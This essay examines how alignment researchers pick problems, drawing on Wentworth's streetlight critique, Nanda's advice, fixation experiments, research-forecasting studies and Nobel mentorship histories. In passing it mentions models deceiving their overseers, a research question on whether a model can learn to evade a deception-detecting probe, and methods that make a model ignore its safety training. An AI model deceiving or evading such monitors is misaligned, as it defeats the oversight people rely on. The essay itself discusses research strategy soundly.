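John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, compares most of his field to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there. His explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* starts with two imaginary newcomers who join a programme such as MATS.

Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, roughly the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the sensors people would use to check have been fooled. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, even though it is hard to measure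 whether they make humanity safer. Wentworth thinks the same selection for easy problems operates across the whole field. He accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but the selection would happen either way.

He also thinks that individuals flinch from the hard part of a problem. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses it, can't see where to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, though often she doesn't need to, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

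Neither mechanism requires a mentor, but a mentor can strengthen both. Hanna benefited from having someone check beforehand that the data existed and that three months would be enough. Those same checks would have ruled out Alice's problem. If nobody makes progress on the central problems of alignment in three months, someone who extends an agenda will rarely be offered one of them. She may also learn to treat slow progress as a sign of a bad question.

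Wentworth describes a similar filter on agendas. He imagines the head of an AI company who hears two accounts of the risk and adopts the one that seems to let him keep racing. If the company then hires researchers who accept that account, those researchers will mentor its newcomers.

In the essay, Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on the wrong things and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He therefore offers a mechanism without much evidence of how often it operates. One commenter who had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in two years agreed that the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. But a later reviewer thought much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, and read most of the essay as a complaint that the average researcher's taste differs from Wentworth's.

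A more interesting reply is that people who refuse to flinch from a hard problem may spend years stuck on one that doesn't matter, because theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are the hard ones. The commenter who made this argument guessed that such perseverance has historically harmed alignment research about as much as streetlighting has. People can also become entrenched in this way without a mentor's influence. On this view, Alice's decision to leave and Bob's decision to stay may both have been right.

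Even Wentworth's view doesn't clearly count against Hanna, whose probes are part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. Another researcher compared Wentworth to the language specialists who insisted that neural networks were missing the essence of language while the networks kept getting better. In the exchange that followed, Wentworth agreed that interpretability was plausibly on track to handle the core problems, if the field had about ten times as long as he expected it to have.

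His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he says can see ways to approach the hard problems, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the current field. That would protect them from the existing field's mistakes, but they would still be exposed to each other's mistakes.

A physics doctoral student then asked in the comments whether to apply to MATS, fearing that it would lead to streetlight research. One person answered that even a useless project would be a chance to argue about priorities, and that the student could drop it afterwards. Another thought that it would use up the student's motivation and surround them with people who would press them towards the same sort of work long after the programme ended. A commenter who defended MATS called its mentorship and peer criticism incredibly valuable, but agreed that scholars shouldn't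 have to write competitive grant applications so early. The commenter wanted some scholars to have one or two years to explore without a six-month deadline.

### What newcomers absorb without a mentor

A student who stays away from MATS will still read papers and talk to people. Learning from a hundred papers on probes is much like hearing a hundred verdicts from one mentor. The papers differ in detail, but most of their authors assume that reading activations is worthwhile, and reading another hundred won't correct that assumption. The student also can't ask a paper why its authors didn't work on something else.

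So we should compare Hanna's inherited framing with the one she would have picked up anyway, perhaps from whichever researchers were most visible online when she got interested. Her mentor's $b$ might be smaller than theirs. The case for entrenchment holds only if his framing is more mistaken than the alternative or harder for her to give up. The second seems more plausible, since she owes him her first paper and her reference but owes nothing to researchers whose work she has only read.

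Working inside a framing can also make its faults easier to see. Someone who has spent two years on probes knows which results other people failed to replicate and which successes depended on a convenient dataset. Nanda has spent years on interpretability. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reports that Nanda went from hoping the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models to seeing it as one useful tool among many. He still runs an interpretability team, though, so his example is better evidence that an insider can lower his expectations of an agenda than that he would leave it.

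### Nanda on forming his own views

Nanda had earlier described, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), how he heard as a newcomer that he should think for himself. He took this to mean that he had to settle which research directions were useful before he accepted a permanent position, which made him so anxious that he almost gave up on the field. He recommends a much slower process, in which a newcomer starts by deferring, then gradually builds more detailed models of where she is deferring and why.

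He did three internships in a year, on mathematical theory, fairness and bias in machine learning, and interpretability. Then he joined Anthropic to work with Chris Olah, where one of his top priorities was to absorb as many of Olah's conceptual frameworks as he could. He thinks a research mentor's purpose is to lend out such frameworks. But he also recommends learning several people's models well enough to compare them, and asking researchers how they disagree with others and why they aren't working on something else. In the error model, those questions help because they bring in opinions with a different $b$.

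Nanda isn't convinced that his own views are more accurate than those of smart people who have thought about a question for longer. He cares about having his own views mainly because they keep him motivated and help him do better research. He imagines ten good researchers with different beliefs. He argues that a newcomer who picks one at random, fully adopts that person's views and joins their agenda will get much more done than a newcomer who gives each view 10% credence, even if only one of the ten is right.

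This depends on newcomers picking different people. Suppose one of ten researchers is right. If ten newcomers each choose at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them joins that researcher. If they all follow the most famous one, and fame is no guide to being right, the chance is 10%. On average one newcomer joins the right researcher in both cases, so the harm from crowding isn't visible in any individual's chances.

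Nanda does worry about something close to this, which he calls an information cascade. One person works on a problem because a respected researcher believes in it, a third person sees two believers and is more impressed, and so on. To avoid adding to it, he keeps the beliefs he reaches through his own judgment separate from those he holds after considering other people's opinions. He wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on keeping the community's beliefs healthy in this way.

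Nanda wrote the essay after a bit more than a year of full-time safety research, and said he was still very confused. It describes one person's experience, and unlike Hanna, he had tried several groups before settling in one. The essay also shows how a view built up gradually can still depend on other people's judgment. His account of why advanced AI is dangerous had grown from a vague worry into a detailed story about how training could produce a system with the wrong goals, but he points out that it still takes a lot on trust, including that such AI will arrive at all and that deep learning will produce it. Hanna could likewise write twenty careful pages on how probes fail and still be deferring to her mentor on whether deception is the main danger.

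To decide how far to defer to someone, Nanda asks whether they would know if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. This is close to Kahneman and Klein's test, and Hanna can apply it to each of her mentor's beliefs separately. Her mentor would soon know if he were wrong about a dataset, but he might not find out during his career if he were wrong about deception, so she would have to look for reasons outside his group. Nanda suggests spending perhaps 10% of one's time on this kind of high-level thinking, or about six working days in a three-month fellowship.

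## Experiments on fixation and on predicting research results

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned alignment newcomers to mentors and compared the problems they later chose. Existing experiments each test one part of the argument. Some test whether practice with one approach keeps people from seeing a better one, as the entrenchment claim requires. Others test whether experts can predict which research ideas will work, which matters because Hanna learns from her mentor's verdicts.

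### Water jars

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out exact amounts of water using three unmarked jars. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* gives an example with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The answer is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After several problems with that solution, people got one that also had a shorter solution, such as measuring 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The long method still works there, but so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3. A later problem could be solved only by the short method.

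*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that 77% of first-year college students' solutions to the first two problems with a shortcut used the long method. Many participants then said that the problem that needed the short method could not be solved. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that a control group with no practice solved it quickly. Psychologists use the German word "Einstellung" for this kind of mental set.

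Luchins believed that one practice problem was enough to produce the effect and that further practice made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by giving 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut on both of the first two chances | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
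| Solved the problem that needed it | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used it on both later chances | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

After a single practice problem, most people no longer noticed the shortcut. Once the long method failed, people who had done up to ten practice problems could nearly always find the shortcut, but fewer than half of those who had done forty could. If research works the same way, Hanna might stop looking for alternatives to probes within weeks, and only much later lose the ability to find one when probes fail. The toy model of apprenticeship length assumes the same harm each year, so it can't represent two harms that arrive at different times. The groups that practised averaged only about twelve people, though, and those who did forty jar problems may have done worse because they were bored.

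Shulman also points out that the long method takes only a few seconds, so looking for a shortcut might take more time than it saves. Some of these people may have been sensible to keep using the long method, as Hanna may be sensible to stay with probes because new methods would take five months to learn.

A warning helps people overcome fixation. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the shorter solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). But the warning also hinted that there was something to find, and nobody can give Hanna that hint about probes. Luchins later tried using real jars and water, without much success. *Einstellung defused*, which reports two newer experiments with jars at a sink, suggests that they can help.

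People stuck to the long method more under time pressure. In another experiment that Shulman describes, people used it less when they had more time to reflect. These results fit the complaint that six-month grants keep junior researchers on safe projects, although the time pressure in these experiments lasted minutes.

### Chess players and a familiar checkmate

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested whether experts are also vulnerable to fixation. They showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest. One was a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. All the players soon saw the familiar sequence and then said they were looking for a shorter one.

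None of the Candidate Masters found the three-move solution. Of the Masters, who are stronger, 18% found it, as did half of the International Masters, who are stronger still. The experimenters then moved one piece so that the famous sequence no longer worked, and everyone who had failed now found the shorter one. Seeing the familiar solution had made these experts perform like players about three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game.

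In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same psychologists tracked players' eyes. The players reported that they were searching for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they already had. The effect continued after the famous solution was removed from the position. Players who had first seen the position with both solutions then took 78 seconds to find the three-move mate, while equally strong players who had not seen the earlier version took 37.

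After six years, Hanna could sincerely say that she had considered other agendas and found them weaker. But the chess players also believed they were considering alternatives, so her own account of how open-minded she is would be poor evidence of independent judgment.

The strongest players resisted fixation best, so the results don't show that expertise itself makes people rigid. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found another limit on the effect. They gave experts and novices positions where the familiar move was either good but not the best, or a blunder. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually stopped looking at it. When it was good, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout.

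This limit reassures me less about alignment than it would about chess, because a chess player can see that a move loses the queen. If probes are the wrong approach, Hanna's projects may still work on current models and lead to decent papers, so probes will look good enough for years.

### Designers who copy an example

David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the idea of fixation to design in 1991. They asked student designers, working alone, for ideas for products such as a spill-proof coffee cup, a measuring cup for blind people and a bicycle rack for cars. The rack had to be easy to mount, fit all bikes and cars, and damage neither. *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack*, a catalogue entry for the problem, suggests an hour for the task. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* explains that half the participants saw the brief and a picture of an existing design, while the other half saw only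 the brief.

Those who saw the picture put more of its features into their own designs, including its flaws. Jansson and Smith found the same tendency in experienced designers, although later experiments have had mixed results. The subtitle of *Exposure effects in design idea generation* also raises another explanation, that people reproduce some features they were likely to draw anyway. The group without a picture helps separate the two explanations because it gives some idea of what people draw unprompted.

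The three questions Hanna's mentor offers in her first week are examples of this kind. All three involve probes, and so did her own follow-up. She could protect herself a little by writing down five questions of her own before she hears his, although nobody has tested whether that works for research questions.

In all these experiments, the fixation lasts at most an hour, and the experimenter knows that a better answer exists. Entrenchment is supposed to last years and to persist through conferences, failed projects and arguments with colleagues, any of which might act like Luchins's warning. But no participant's salary or reputation depended on the long method. The experiments make it plausible that a familiar approach narrows what people notice, but they don't show whether six years on an agenda makes someone worse at choosing the next one.

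### Can experts tell which idea will work?

Apprenticeship has its own problem if mentors can't predict results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested prediction with pairs of ideas from published AI papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to read descriptions that left out the results and say which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests.

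Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs on five topics. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes apiece. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Random guessing would average 50%, so the vote showed no sign of skill.

With only 45 pairs, though, the true figure could plausibly lie between 34% and 63%. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset, so the experts might have done better on ordinary pairs.

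Taking the best expert on each topic raises the score to 60.0%. But Wen and colleagues picked those experts using the same pairs, about nine per topic. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best score among them would average about 69%, so the 60% doesn't show that any of the experts was skilled.

Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, so the experts did share some opinions, but those were right only about half the time. One shared error seems to have been a preference for mathematical complexity. The experts often picked the more mathematical idea in pairs where it had failed. Under the earlier error model, collecting more verdicts from people with that preference won't remove this error.

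### What a model learned from outcomes

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 older pairs labelled with the winner, and let it consult earlier papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585, up from about 52% of the full set before training. It also scored 63.6% on 33 pairs built from unpublished projects, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out luck.

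*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) followed this up with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained on the outcomes scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, a much larger model without that training, scored 61.1%.

Kahneman and Klein's first condition for trusting intuition was that the environment contains cues that predict outcomes. These results suggest that such cues exist, at least for benchmark scores, and that the experts hadn't learned them. A researcher sees the outcomes of perhaps a few dozen projects up close, while the model was trained on thousands.

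The results also partly support Nanda's comparison of verdicts to labelled data. The model learned from labels, but those labels were real outcomes rather than a mentor's opinions.

Explanations helped the models less than one might expect. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning as well as the answers, it scored only about 48%. Mule and colleagues had more success with reasoning, but their model scored 71.35% when it had to explain its choice, compared with 77.1% when it only named the winner. Hanna still has reason to ask her mentor for explanations. GPT-4.1 was close to chance when it wrote its own, so many of them were probably bad, whereas her mentor gave a good reason for rejecting the bigger classifier.

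### Were the experts outside their specialty?

Wen and colleagues matched the experts to topics. 68% had published on the topic they judged, and the rest had read widely on it. The study therefore mostly doesn't support the objection that these experts knew little about the ideas they judged, whereas a mentor judges ideas in his own area.

A narrower version of the reply is more convincing. The topics were as broad as "alignment" and "reasoning", and someone who has published on alignment may never have trained a probe. The experts had published as few as two papers, and they had nine minutes with a written summary. Hanna's mentor has supervised thirty projects and can ask her questions, so he might well do better on probes, but nobody has measured whether he does.

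The pairs also don't test the easiest part of a mentor's job, which is rejecting bad ideas. Both ideas in a pair had already made it into a paper, if only as a baseline, so somebody had thought each of them worth running. Hanna's mentor spends much of his time rejecting ideas that would never get that far. Someone who can't say which idea in a pair works better may still be very good at spotting bad ones.

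More importantly, the experts had to predict which idea would score higher, and research taste covers much more than that. Hanna's mentor rejected the idea of using a bigger classifier because nobody would do anything differently afterwards, even though he never doubted that it could raise the probe's score from 95% to 98%. A test based on benchmark results can't measure that kind of judgment.

This last reply helps the mentor less than it might seem to. Benchmark results arrive quickly and are easy to read, so researchers have had the best chance to learn to predict them. If experts predict these results poorly, we have little reason to expect them to do better at predicting which direction will matter in ten years.

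### Ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the idea came from then scored the result, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones the ideas alone had received earlier.

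| Average score out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, expected or actual effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, expected or actual effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before people tried them. Afterward, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, and they lost their lead. The final difference between the two groups could be due to chance when each idea counts once.

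The average scores for human ideas changed little, but the scores of individual ideas changed a lot. The correlation between an idea's overall score and that of the finished work was only 0.16, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For effectiveness, it was 0.02. An idea's initial score therefore barely predicted how reviewers would rate the finished work. With only 19 ideas, the true correlation for overall scores could still be above 0.5. Different reviewers also gave the two sets of scores, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

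The written reviews suggest what went wrong. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed and asked whether success would be interesting. Afterwards they noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked when they saw only the proposal.

Hanna's rating session has the same weakness, since she and her mentor score ten ideas that nobody has tried. This is a good reason to spend three months on one idea, because she will learn things from the work that neither she nor her mentor could have put in the table.

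The study also gives some support for the value of the mentor's practical knowledge. The human experts were better than the AI system at proposing experiments feasible within three months. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and six included human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Excluding those six didn't change the main result. Still, Hanna's mentor had ruled out problems like these before she arrived.

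### How much a verdict is worth

The earlier calculation assumed that a mentor labels 70% of ideas correctly, so Hanna learns as much from about six of his verdicts as from one real outcome. If he is right 60% of the time, she needs 25 verdicts to learn as much, and her hundred verdicts a year equal four real tests instead of sixteen. That is still slightly more than the two or three she could run alone. If he is right 50% of the time, she learns nothing from his verdicts.

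Nobody knows which figure applies to alignment mentors, but finding out would be fairly easy. Before each round of projects, mentors could look at pairs of proposals from their own area and write down which one would produce a clear result by the end of the round. A programme would need about 200 such predictions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from random guessing. MATS has had more than 100 mentors, so two predictions each would be enough. They should judge only projects they don't supervise, so that they can't make their own predictions come true.

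## What scientists say about how they learned to choose problems

Nobody has measured how often alignment mentors' judgments are right, but many of the most successful scientists are convinced they learned to choose problems from a teacher. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman collected the best-known testimony in *Scientific Elite* (1977). She traced the careers of the American scientists who had won Nobel Prizes by 1972 and interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. Her interviews had already provided much of the evidence for Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which quotes many of the laureates without naming them.

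### What laureates said they took from their teachers

Of the 55 American laureates in Merton's count, 34 had worked under at least one Nobel prizewinner when they were young. By 1972 the figure was 48 of 92, or just over half.

Almost all the laureates stressed finding problems as well as solving them. They said that taste in picking fundamentally important problems mattered most in their work, and they usually traced it to their training. One remembered a leading chemist who steered him towards important things and away from "endless detail". Another learned in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment is as hard to do as an important one, and often harder. Hanna could learn the same lesson from her list of ten ideas, since building a bigger classifier might take her as long as explaining the twelve odd transcripts.

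Merton concluded that great scientists pass on techniques and information, but that the standards they convey matter more. Laureates often scrapped papers they could easily have published. The biologist Seymour Benzer stopped writing so many papers after Max Delbrück wrote to Benzer's wife to say that her husband should. Benzer said Delbrück had saved him by doing so from going "down the biochemical drain."

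Apprentices also gained confidence from watching a teacher take on something hard and succeed, often after a long delay. They concluded that they could aim high too. This confidence is separate from knowing which ideas are good, because someone with excellent judgment about problems could still pick the safe ones.

Zuckerman found that most future laureates were quite selective in choosing their mentors, and that they generally joined them before either had won the prize, according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* (Chariker, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). *Social stratification in science* (Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, 2024) describes her picture as a mutual search, in which eminent scientists look for outstanding students while ambitious students look for the leaders of their field. Family could help students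 learn who those leaders were. Over half of the laureates she studied had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or physicians.

This makes the testimony harder to interpret. Choosing a mentor already involves judging which problems are worth years of work, so many of these people had some judgment, or could rely on the judgment of someone at home, before their apprenticeship began.

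### Krebs and his teacher's tools

Hans Krebs, who won the Nobel Prize in 1953, assisted the biochemist Otto Warburg in Berlin from 1926 to 1930, according to the Nobel Prize's *Hans Krebs*. He described his debt to Warburg in "The Making of a Scientist" (*Nature*, 1967). He thought that a distinguished teacher passes on high standards above all.

But Krebs also learned from Warburg how to cut living tissue into thin slices and how to use manometry, which tracks a tissue's chemistry through changes in gas pressure, according to *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs (1900-81), pioneer of modern medicine* (2009). He used both techniques in all three of his major works, on how the body detoxifies ammonia (1933), gets energy from food (1937) and makes new glucose (1963).

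Krebs's career therefore doesn't fit neatly with the idea that standards matter more than techniques. A technique also affects which questions look answerable. Someone who can measure the chemistry of a slice of liver will notice questions about liver that others dismiss as hopeless, and may later remember this as good taste. Similarly, Hanna's skill with probes makes some questions look feasible and leaves others looking vague.

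After Krebs left his teacher, Warburg, he began independent research and used Warburg's methods on his own questions. ChemistryViews' *Glossary of Names* credits Siegfried Thannhauser, a professor at Freiburg, with making his independent research possible.

Krebs admired Warburg but knew his weaknesses. The Royal College of Physicians' *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs* describes Warburg as autocratic, touchy and full of prejudices, and says that Krebs was aware of these failings but remained under his influence for the rest of his career. Noticing a mentor's faults evidently doesn't end his influence. These were mostly faults of character, though, and a student can find his teacher unbearable and still share all his scientific assumptions.

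### Quarrels over credit

Kanigel (1986), in *Apprentice to Genius*, follows a chain of American pharmacologists in which Bernard Brodie trained Julius Axelrod, who trained Solomon Snyder, who trained Candace Pert. In passages reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Apprentice to Genius* (2021), colleagues remember Brodie wandering into fields he barely knew. He didn't much like reading journals and preferred to ask people what they knew, sometimes so naively that he seemed almost stupid. An admirer said he would end up asking "just the questions you should have asked ten years ago".

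An apprentice who picked up that habit would have learned to leave a field as well as enter one. The entrenchment claim tends to rest on the idea that a mentor's framing is a fixed set of beliefs, but some mentors may pass on a restlessness that partly protects their students from entrenchment. The colleagues' memories show that Brodie worked this way, but not that his students learned the habit from him.

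Martin Zatz, who had worked in Axelrod's laboratory, asked Kanigel whether he would discuss the disadvantage of the mentor chain, that nobody gets anywhere without being in one. Zatz may have been thinking of jobs and introductions as much as taste. Brodie doesn't fit this claim well. He had dropped out of high school and been a gambler and a boxer before he became a scientist, and although a research director named James Shannon launched his career, he didn't come from a famous line of teachers.

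Some of the mentors and students in this chain fell out over credit. Kirkus Reviews (1986) reports that Brodie and Axelrod fought over the discovery that microsomes, tiny structures in liver cells, are the body's main way of breaking down poisons. Axelrod was furious that he didn't get sole credit, and the two eventually split and he built up his own laboratory. Snyder still spoke glowingly of his years with Axelrod. But when Snyder got the credit for discovering the opiate receptor, the site where drugs such as morphine act, Pert felt that she should at least have shared it.

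These quarrels were about who had done the work. A student can claim credit for a discovery without rejecting the mentor's way of thinking about the field.

Merton's laureates explain why a student might have to leave even if he agreed with his mentor about everything. One said that when a job candidate has published only with a famous scientist, people wonder how much of the work was his and how he will do outside that laboratory. If he then does good work alone, they also think better of his part in the earlier papers. Famous scientists tend to get too much of the credit, which Merton called the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In 1973 he admitted that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been a coauthor of the paper.

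Hanna might leave her mentor even though she still believes in probes, because nobody will credit her with their success while he is a coauthor on the papers.

### Hamming at lunch and Alon's three months

Other scientists put more weight on what people must do for themselves. In his 1986 talk "You and Your Research", the mathematician Richard Hamming, who spent three decades at Bell Labs, recalled joining the chemists there for lunch and asking what the important problems in their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on, and later why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important or likely to lead to anything important. They stopped welcoming him at the table. Months later, one chemist told him that he had thought about the question all summer. He hadn't changed his research, but he felt that thinking about it had been well worth it.

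Hamming considered a problem important only if it had large consequences and people had a way to attack it, which is why he said time travel isn't an important problem. He also kept Friday afternoons for thinking about where his field was going, about the share of time Nanda suggests for high-level thinking.

Hamming learned a lot from being near other scientists, though it seems possible to follow his advice without a mentor. He ran the computing machines at Los Alamos during the war, where he saw Richard Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe up close. He envied them and wanted to know why they were so different from him.

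Uri Alon, who runs a biology laboratory at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, is more explicit about the mentor's part. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), he complains that scientists rarely discuss the subject and expect newcomers to work it out alone or by watching their teachers. He compares problems on feasibility, such as how long the project should take, and on interest, meaning how much it would add to what people know. A scientist can drop any problem that is worse than another on both scales. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, along which more feasibility means less interest.

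Suppose Hanna is considering four questions.

| Question | Expected months | Interest out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the probe detect hidden mistakes in code? | 3 | 5 |
| Does it work in another language? | 4 | 3 |
| Can a model learn to evade it? | 5 | 8 |
| When do models deceive at all? | 24 | 9 |

Hanna can drop the question about another language, because the one about code is quicker and more interesting. Alon would have a beginner start with the easier remaining problems, which bring quick encouragement, and then move to more interesting ones. Hanna would therefore take the question about code first and the one about evasion second. His reasoning is close to the case for extending a mentor's agenda.

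But the choice depends on who assigns the interest scores. If her mentor convinces her that the last question deserves only a 4, the evasion question scores higher on both scales, and the last question drops off her list. Alon worries about this because he thinks interest is personal, and that a scientist has to hear an inner voice over the opinions of colleagues. He suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth, and trusting ideas that have kept coming back for months or years more than ones that occurred to you last week.

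Students and postdocs who join Alon's laboratory must wait three months before committing to a problem. They read, talk and plan, and then the group celebrates the start of the research. Under that rule, Hanna would have spent her whole fellowship choosing a question, but she chose hers in the first week. Alon admits that not everyone has the time or freedom to do this, especially when money is short and a grant deadline is close.

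His version of self-direction still involves a lot of mentoring. The mentor asks what a student admires in science and enjoys outside it, looks for a pattern, and uses it to help choose a project. He recommends this for people late in a doctorate or in a postdoc. He also expects projects to go wrong. A student sets out to answer one question, gets lost when the experiments stop working, and may then notice a better question in the material. The mentor's job is then to support the student through the confusion and leave room to change direction, much as Hanna's mentor did when the probe fired on the villain's dialogue.

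The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Merton describes the laureates who thanked their teachers as also being self-directed people who moved on once they thought a field was largely exhausted. One recalled being given a problem early on that he could not fail to solve, because the method was well established. He chose instead to work on something nobody knew anything about, and it became one of his main contributions. In the other group, Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mentorship* describes the immunologist Peter Doherty's research career as highly unconventional, but he too stresses the importance of mentors, provided they challenge students and don't hand them everything.

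Both groups describe learning near someone with good judgment and then choosing a problem that person hadn't chosen for them. Nanda's path in alignment roughly followed this pattern. The accounts differ on when to make that choice. Krebs left after four years, while the laureate with the safe problem turned away from it early in his career.

### Why successful scientists are poor witnesses

Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates, so her book leaves out scientists who learned equally confident tastes from equally impressive teachers and then spent thirty years on problems that led nowhere. Dörfler and Eden's *Becoming a Nobel Laureate* (2017) has the same gap, because they interviewed 19 leading scientists, 17 of them laureates. Hamming says he was interested in the difference between people who did great work and those who might have, but he didn't study it systematically.

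Selection could produce the laureates' pattern even if famous teachers taught nothing. For example, a field might have 1,000 young scientists, of whom 100 are exceptional. One in ten of the exceptional scientists would win a major prize wherever they trained, and none of the others would. Famous teachers have 100 places and, being good judges of people, give 60 of them to exceptional students. Six of the ten eventual winners would then have trained with a famous teacher, which is about the proportion that Merton found. All six might sincerely thank their teachers, even though they would have won wherever they trained.

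Real selection was also strong. Merton notes that six universities awarded 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but trained 69% of the future laureates who earned such doctorates. Their graduates were therefore about eight times as likely to win a Nobel Prize as those from other universities. The top twelve universities also kept 70% of the future laureates they had trained, compared with 28% of their other graduates, so they seem to have recognised many of them early. Staying at a rich university may also have helped them win.

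Another problem is that teachers influence the prize, so a student with ordinary taste could win it with the help of a persistent patron. Bukodi and colleagues report that Zuckerman gives many examples of laureates who nominated former students and lobbied for them, often strenuously. The historian Elisabeth Crawford went further, arguing that little separates laureates from other leading scientists except "successive prize decisions by scientific corporations in Sweden". Zuckerman accepted that many scientists without the prize were the laureates' equals.

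Chariker and colleagues tested whether laureates cluster in academic families more than chance would predict. They used a crowd-sourced record of 57,831 scientists, including 402 laureates, linked through doctoral supervision, and compared it with a thousand random reassignments of the prizes. The real laureates had more laureates among their academic ancestors, descendants and close relatives than other scientists did. Coincidence is unlikely to explain this, but talented people choosing each other would produce the same clusters.

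A shared topic would have the same effect. Chariker and colleagues found groups of related laureates who had won in the same category. If a teacher works in a field that is about to advance quickly, her students start with the right equipment and questions, and several of them may win without having learned to choose problems. That would still be a good reason to join her, but it wouldn't help the students pick their next field. Studies that compare prizewinners' students with similar students of other scientists can deal with some of these problems.

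A scientist who tried six things, of which one worked, may also misremember that one as a deliberate choice and the teacher who encouraged it as wise. Merton trusted the laureates when they said that famous scientists get too much credit, because they were admitting to an unfair advantage. That reason for trust doesn't apply to their testimony about taste, because it is flattering to have a rare feeling for important problems and to have got it from a great scientist.

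Interviewing scientists before any of them is famous partly avoids the bias of hearing only from those who succeeded. Root-Bernstein, Bernstein and Garnier (1995) used interviews with 40 scientists, conducted four times between 1958 and 1978. Four of the 40 eventually won Nobel Prizes. However, the interviews were mainly about work habits, hobbies and attitudes to science, rather than who had taught the scientists to choose problems.

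### What apprentices believed they were learning

The laureates' accounts are better evidence of what apprentices thought their teachers were passing on. They remembered a teacher who wouldn't let them polish a measurement, and one who told them to publish less. Someone could watch for these things in a laboratory today. The accounts also fit the earlier argument that Hanna needs to see what her mentor rejects, because much of what the laureates remembered was being told what not to do.

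The confidence the scientists described is harder to reproduce in alignment. A young chemist could gain it by watching her teacher spend five years on a long shot and then seeing the experiment work. Hanna may learn to take risks of that size from a mentor before anyone knows whether the mentor's own bet on future systems was right.

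## Career records: staying close to a mentor's topics or leaving them

Zuckerman interviewed scientists who had already won Nobel Prizes. Online databases of who supervised whom now let researchers follow tens of thousands of former students, most of whom never won a prize. Several teams have used these databases to compare students who stayed on their mentor's topics with those who moved away. The findings seem to conflict, because those who moved away tend to win more prizes, but those who stayed tend to win more grants.

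Part of the trouble is that the teams mean different things by staying.

### Measuring how far a student has moved

Topic distance is a measure, taken from citations or text, of how far a former student's papers lie from the mentor's. In the citation version, researchers draw a network of both people's papers and join two papers whenever some later paper cites both. Readers who cite two papers together presumably think they have something in common. The distance between two papers is the number of steps along the shortest path, and the topic distance is the average over every pairing of a student's paper with a mentor's:

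$$L = \frac{1}{|E|\,|R|}\sum_{e \in E,\; r \in R} d(e, r)$$

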